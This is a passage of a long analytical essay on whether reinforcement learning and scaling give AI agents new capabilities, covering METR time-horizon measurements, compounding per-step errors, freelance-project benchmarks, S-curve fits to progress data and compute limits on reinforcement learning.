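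Cai and colleagues found problems that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could barely solve, or narrowly failed to solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems and then continued with reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, though 20 solutions per round is far fewer than ordinary distillation uses.

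A model can sometimes learn to solve harder problems by training on its own answers to easier ones. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had small transformers solve the parts of a harder problem, joined the answers by a fixed rule and trained the models on the result. Over 12 rounds, a model that began with routes through a single room learned to find routes through up to 13 connected rooms, and it averaged 80.9% on mazes with 2 to 13 rooms. The method needed high initial accuracy, since a model that started at 79.9% on single rooms, instead of 99.4%, ended at only 19.4%. Shin and colleagues also found that briefly training a model this way first could get reinforcement learning started on tasks where direct attempts rarely succeeded.

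These methods all keep the same architecture, and most keep the same learning algorithm. But they add more than computation, because someone had to choose the partial credit, the sequence of tasks or the way to join the parts. The results support critics' claim that running an unchanged training recipe for longer can leave a model stuck at zero, but not the stronger claim that only a successor technology can get it unstuck.

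### From small models to agents

Most of these models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the tasks often involve invented strings or symbols. Yuan's and Sun's experiments still refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a language model beyond what it could previously do in a realistic number of attempts. But the failures of small models can't establish a limit for large ones, which may produce the first success that training needs. Whether returns to this kind of training are levelling off at the largest scale is a separate question.

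Invented tasks let researchers know exactly which skills a model has learned. In a real software project, the work may divide into components in several ways, and an agent may succeed by a route that nobody thought to test. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues that coordinating tool calls, so that each result determines the next action, is harder for agents than making each call. It recommends training agents on whole multi-step tasks instead of only drilling separate skills, which agrees with Yuan's controls.

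Yue and colleagues also note that the models they studied could not revise an answer after feedback. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message gets information that was not in the original question. Comparing single answers before and after training is therefore weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affects an agent's ability to use feedback.

### Whether a one-in-a-million success is already a capability

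Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call a behaviour accessible if a model can produce it within a realistic budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it brings inaccessible behaviour within reach. They offer no experiments, but they show mathematically how far elicitation can go. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward correct answers while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

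q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers have a total probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.05, correct answers end up with a probability of about 99.8%. With β at 0.1 they reach only about 2%. If p(y) is exactly zero, no reward can raise it. The formula leaves out the work of finding the first success.

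Li and Liu distinguish behaviour that is merely rare from behaviour behind a barrier, which the model can reach only through a long series of unlikely steps. More sampling will uncover the first kind, but the second usually requires search, feedback or rewards along the way. Qu focuses more on predicting what training will do, and counts even a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts as amplification.

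Under Li and Liu's definition, the same training can be elicitation for a laboratory that can make ten million attempts and creation for a user who can make only ten. Some limit on attempts is necessary, though this result may seem unsatisfactory. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Without a limit, every model would already have every ability that text can express, and the critics could not say that anything is missing.

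For most purposes, then, a success that comes once in a million attempts is not yet a capability. At one cent per attempt, each success would cost about $10,000, and the user would also need a reliable way to recognise it. An agent that succeeded dependably could pass the working test for a new agentic capability if it also handled fresh tasks and planted obstacles. The improvement need not involve a new internal method, so someone who reserves "new in kind" for new methods can still call it elicitation.

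The difference between creating a capability and drawing out an existing one is also less clear for long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right half the time would finish the whole task about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will finish more often than not. The agent could already do every step, but before the training it could not have been expected to finish the whole task in any practical number of attempts.

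Critics have a better case when the agent lacks the right approach altogether. Krishnamurthy's forward-only model did not learn to work backwards, even though that would have been useful. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as recognising when a ball's path repeats exactly.

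## How agents came to complete longer tasks

In March 2025 the best AI agents could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 they could do the same with tasks that take more than three working days. Both figures are time horizons from METR. The increase matters for the argument about scaling because long tasks require planning and recovering from errors. But developers changed training methods and tools as well as scale during those 20 months, so the cause of the improvement is less clear than its speed.

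### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores each result.

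Skilled people first attempt the tasks, and the researchers average the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. An agent then attempts the same tasks several times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

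Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α depends on how capable the agent is, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

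An agent with a one-hour horizon can do some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at cases where an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, and found that all the attempts had the same result in 83% of these cases. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, and each attempt were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

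### From one hour to 27

The table gives some of the leading results.

| Date of release or report | Agent | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Original suite |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 50 minutes | Original suite |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Enlarged suite |
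| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, longer tasks |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figure for GPT-5, and *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the figure for Opus 4.5.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. The first and last rows of the table imply a doubling about every four months. This need not match the 3.6-month estimate exactly, because METR fits a trend to many models and the tasks changed along the way.

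In January 2026, METR had to enlarge its suite to 228 tasks because agents were becoming too capable for the existing ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. Combining the new results with the old ones for early models gave the same doubling time as before, 196 days, so the change in tasks did not create the trend. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

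The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, but do worse on tasks that need judgement.

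### How uncertain the figures are

Estimates of individual horizons have wide margins of error, as with Opus 4.5, partly because the suite had few long tasks. The human times are uncertain too. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones to set a task's length.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the outside analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long tasks take people. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task takes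 people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same.

An error in the human completion times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

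Equal increases on METR's graph may also represent unequal gains. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also warn that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, which are beyond the range METR's older suite covered.

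### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That inference requires the tasks to resemble ordinary work, but they differ from it in some ways. METR designed them to be self-contained, so that an outsider could do them from the instructions, while employees usually rely on knowledge of their company and its earlier projects. On real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and agents' results fitted their time horizons only when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times. On such work, a one-hour horizon may correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time.

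Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

Data from inside AI companies give much lower figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates time horizons from what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work with AI. Its central estimates at 80% success are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models on an extrapolation of METR's trend. For the same models, the gap was 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. However, the higher figures come from converting scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, which may account for some of the gap.

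Epoch AI reached a similar judgement with a more direct test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not show that an agent can take over three days of someone's job. The trend is still good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified software tasks.

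### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

In a blog post with the same title as the original paper, METR (2025) observed that agents often lack the ability to string actions together more than they lack the skill for each step. Simple arithmetic shows why the two can differ so much. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the agent's chance of finishing n steps is again pⁿ, where p is its success rate per step. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

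n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can complete with 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step benchmark, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while gains per step shrink. Yann LeCun had used the same assumptions to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed because their errors compound. His conclusion follows only if the error rate per step can't keep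 falling.

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a similar model based on time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is its half-life. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well, though it does not match the fitted curve exactly. The next table compares the two for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The last column assumes that half the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours.

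| Task length | One half-life | METR's type of curve | Mixture of hard and easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 13% |

With a single half-life, the agent would almost never finish an eight-hour task, whereas METR's type of curve gives it about a one-in-seven chance. The mixture comes much closer to METR's curve, and it also fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result. An agent's horizon may therefore lengthen partly because it learns to do kinds of task it used to fail at, and partly because it makes fewer random slips on the others.

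### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of an error stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan, so the experiment measured only whether it could keep carrying out simple instructions.

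All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. For a model that stayed at 99% accuracy on every turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

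Within each family of models, larger ones kept working correctly for many more turns. Very large models also largely overcame the problem of long text, staying nearly perfect for 100 turns if the record of their earlier turns contained no errors. But models with more than 200 billion parameters still did worse after seeing their own mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning.

In this experiment, reasoning stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, and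 a developer can do that in the harness without changing the model.

Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could do at most six at 80% accuracy when it had to answer directly, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could do more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Architecture may also matter. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism designed for long texts, beat larger models that used standard attention alone.

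### When agents repair their mistakes

In Sinha and colleagues' scoring, a single wrong total ended the run. But an agent writing software can often run the program, read the error message and fix the fault. The formula for half-success length does not apply in those cases, because it treats every error as ending the run.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes. Only e(1 − r) of its steps then do lasting damage, and the half-success length becomes roughly

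n ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − r))

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none of its errors has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, as if its error rate had fallen to 0.1%. If it could repair every error, this calculation would set no limit on task length. In practice, some errors are permanent, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, and others go unnoticed. Repairs also take time and money.

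Kwa and colleagues thought agents could complete longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, with better reasoning and tool use also contributing. An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, can grow either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them, so the measure can't show whether agents have gained a new ability. Testing agents on tasks with planted errors could show this.

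### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks. It uses 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost about $200.

One project is to make a 3D animation that shows off a new pair of earbuds and their case. The agent gets the client's instructions and any files that came with them. It must model and animate the objects, check how the result looks and export a video that the client can open. Human evaluators compare the video with one made by a freelancer and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. An animation with one badly distorted scene may fail even if the rest is excellent.

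In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. This rise could look steeper than the underlying improvement because the chances of failing at each part of a project compound. If a project had ten independent parts that all had to be acceptable, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to 92% would produce the same overall rise.

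The index is still some of the best evidence that agents can now do work they could not do before. The earlier agents were below the 5% limit in the working test for a new capability, and many of the projects are outside programming and mathematics. But the projects do not isolate any one ability, so the gain could come from better planning, better image handling, more suitable tools or all of these.

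### Whether any single release broke the trend

GPT-5 was not the large jump above the earlier trend that one might expect if a new method had suddenly given agents new abilities. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a great expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He concluded that progress had sped up but without any very large jump, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. GPT-5's horizon was only a quarter longer than that of Grok 4, the previous leader, a gain that takes about six weeks at the 2025 rate.

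Claude Opus 4.6 is a better candidate. Its horizon was nearly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. At the 2025 rate, this increase would have taken almost six months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. That lead is uncertain, because its estimated horizon of 12 hours lies inside the error range for Opus 4.5.

No release has come close to AI Impacts' standard of ten years of progress in a single step, but that standard is nearly impossible to meet when the trend is so fast. With a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. An agent that could do five-hour tasks would have had to jump straight to tasks that take a person more than three centuries of full-time work.

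A forecast from early 2026 shows how regular the trend has been. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The prediction looked too low when Opus 4.6 appeared. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, although the tasks had changed.

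There is some evidence that later models jumped on other measures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says one could argue for a step change on a capability index when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, if only public models are counted. Adding the company's internal models makes the acceleration look more gradual. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and one test of speeding up the training of a small language model. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored about twice the 21% that Anthropic reports for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

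On METR's tasks, the clearer change is in the rate of progress. The length of tasks that agents can complete went from doubling about every 210 days to about every 110. After jets arrived, the clearer change in the airspeed record was also in how fast it rose. The absence of a single large jump therefore doesn't show that developers only extended existing methods.

### How much of the gain came from scale

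Sinha and colleagues compared models from the same family and found that the larger ones carried out the same simple task for longer. This is the cleanest evidence for the effect of scale, but the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the task had little in common with running a software project.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. Agents that could reason and use tools had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks with Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the study used 43 benchmarks instead of METR's tasks, but most of the growth in METR's figures seems to depend on written reasoning, tools or both.

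Scale deserves only part of the credit for written reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, which developers can scale, but models use that compute well because of reinforcement learning, which researchers first had to make work. The pattern of progress also points to this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. *METR time horizons now 10x year* linked the faster growth in time horizons to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable share of computing budgets.

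Outsiders can't divide the credit more exactly, because developers keep most details of their training secret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, some of the recent gain came from new ideas and better experiments that earlier models helped produce.

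To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to take its training methods and harness from March 2025, add only the computation and data available in late 2026, and test the result on METR's new tasks. No one has published such an experiment, so it is unclear whether scaling the same methods would have taken agents from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks. The result on unwritten reasoning suggests that larger pretraining runs alone would have fallen far short.

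The record is stronger evidence against critics who define the paradigm broadly enough to include transformers, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Agents built from that combination went from hour-long tasks to tasks of several days in 20 months, and nothing METR has published suggests that this required a successor to the transformer.

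## Whether agent progress is levelling off

If every paradigm follows an S-curve, AI agents' progress should eventually slow, and some researchers think it already has. A graph of agent performance can flatten because the method can't improve much further. It can also flatten when the method could still improve, either because more computation costs too much or because the benchmark has no tasks hard enough to tell better agents apart.

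### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The most direct argument for a slowdown comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. METR's researchers had tried an S-curve for time horizons and put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve is a logistic:

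h(d) = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. At the midpoint, the horizon is half the ceiling and its growth in minutes is fastest.

The S-curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential trend. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, and GPT-5 one of 124 minutes instead of 137. The GPT-5 error is much larger in minutes, but the GPT-4 error is larger in logarithms because that estimate is off by a factor of two. Fitting in minutes can therefore give very little weight to the early models, which provide most of the evidence for exponential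 growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

### The ceiling that the curve implied

Doubling the horizon at the midpoint, 6 June 2025, gives a rough value for the ceiling. According to tdo, METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours.

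Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data, had already exceeded the 3.4-hour ceiling on the original tasks, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Its margin of error extended below two hours, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is about eight times the ceiling.

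METR had changed its tasks by then, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But this could explain an eightfold difference only if METR had overestimated the length of the new tasks eightfold relative to the old ones. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that a large error in the human times produced only a 2.3-fold shift.

The original tasks also provide a check that doesn't depend on the ceiling. The longest horizon grew by about 12 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5, then by about 40 minutes a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, although the S-curve implied that monthly gains had peaked in June.

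The single S-curve was therefore wrong about the ceiling, and probably about the midpoint too. But Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they did not present the curve as a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and recommended checking the rival models as new data arrived.

### Multiplying two S-curves

Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

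h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b and r are S-curves for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. "Base" here covers pretraining and any later training that doesn't teach reasoning. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. Ge and colleagues interpret this to mean that base models improved quickly until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall progress going.

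They support this with a theorem about a simplified version, in which k identical S-curves have midpoints spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and α is at least 2. Well before its midpoint, each curve grows almost like eˣ, and well after it, each is almost flat. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product at first grows like e^(kx). As the curves flatten one by one, growth continues at a lower rate, with

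log f(x) ≈ −(α/2) · (k − x/α)²

After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. An observer could easily mistake the long rise for a single exponential, especially with few data points.

A numerical example shows how the rise slows. With three curves, midpoints at years 4, 8 and 12, and x measured in years, the product behaves as follows:

| Time | Curves still rising quickly | Doubling time of the product |
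|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 3 | 2.8 months |
| Year 6 | 2 | 4.2 months |
| Year 10 | 1 | 8.3 months |
| Year 14 | 0 | 5.7 years |

The theorem therefore predicts that doubling times get longer before the final plateau. In METR's data, the doubling time instead fell from about seven months to about four. The fitted model can allow for this because its formula includes a "1 +". Reasoning adds nothing to growth while r is near zero, but it can speed growth up when r starts to rise. A model in which reasoning arrives late fits the record better than a fixed set of curves that all start rising together.

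The two-curve model stayed close to METR's older exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending a seven-month doubling from GPT-5's horizon gives about 7 hours for that date. Reasoning's contribution could at most double after its midpoint, so if the base curve had nearly flattened by then, the overall ceiling was no more than about 14 hours. The best horizon in November was roughly twice that ceiling. The two-curve model missed by less than the single curve did, and the change of tasks makes its miss less certain.

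The horizons of models that answer without written reasoning have doubled about once a year, which is also some evidence against a flat base curve.

Even so, a steady trend may depend on new components arriving. If reasoning supplied much of the growth after 2024, extending the trend to 2030 assumes that something else will drive growth when reasoning stops improving. Ge and colleagues say their data cannot show whether another breakthrough of that size will come. Their idea is hard to refute in general, because anyone can add a third curve after the second one fails, but it becomes testable when someone names a component and predicts when it will flatten, as they did for reasoning.

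### A forecast that was too low, then too high

People who expected continued growth also had trouble predicting its speed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The earlier trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra pointed out that agents had also managed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

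The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to the January forecast. An overestimate in February may entirely account for the apparent marked slowdown since then, from 12 hours to 27 in nine months, or a little more than one doubling. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and if its true horizon was 5.3 hours, horizons doubled about every four months after that. METR's November estimate, based on many models, was a doubling every 3.6 months.

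The online post that attributed the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning also predicted a slowdown. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a doubling every seven months in 2027, as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computation.

METR's figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown so far, though the forecast still has a year to run. One reason may be that AI systems now do more of the research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz) and saw no strong diminishing returns. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The assessment covers only one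 company, and METR notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Individual runs of reinforcement learning do show S-shaped returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring them. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Its success rate R followed

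R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computation used in reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the gain arrives. If B is 1, going from half the possible gain to 90% takes nine times as much computation, and reaching 99% takes eleven times as much again.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of one long run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This is good evidence that a fixed model, trained in a fixed way on fixed data, approaches a ceiling.

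But some changes to the setup raised the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

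A plateau in one training run doesn't show that reinforcement learning has saturated, because a larger model or a better recipe may continue to improve. The limits of optical lithography moved in a similar way when engineers changed lenses and resists. Khatri and colleagues also measured answers to single problems, and left training on multi-step agent tasks for future work.

It can be hard to tell whether even a single training run is approaching a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 programming problems. After 200 training steps, an S-curve, which eventually levels off, fitted the results about as well as a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of computation brings the same gain. They continued both runs to 350 steps, nearly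 doubling the computation. The mathematics run stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

Of two runs with the same base model and method, only one levelled off, and which one could not be predicted from the early results. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. This matters for agents because they need skills beyond those they were trained on.

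### When more computation costs too much

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very fast at first because they started with so little. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning in R1-Zero as for pretraining. From that starting point, using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total computation by only about a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about three and a half, and any further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. OpenAI increased this training more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Developers can't keep making such increases for long unless their total computing capacity grows just as fast.

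Capacity is growing more slowly than that. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. Toby Ord estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. That 10,000-fold increase would take ten years, unless developers moved computation from other uses or found more efficient methods.

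Inference has more room to grow in the short term. In a November report, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit this work better. It expects this growth to slow too.

These figures support the cost argument better than the ceiling argument. A method can still improve with more computation when nobody can afford to supply it, and cheaper chips or better algorithms can then restart progress. Growth in computation also doesn't determine the pace of progress by itself. Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, but agents' time horizons began to double faster.

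### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

Scores on a benchmark can follow an S-curve even if models keep improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the MMLU exams. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Someone who plotted these scores without knowing about the errors might think language models had nearly stopped improving.

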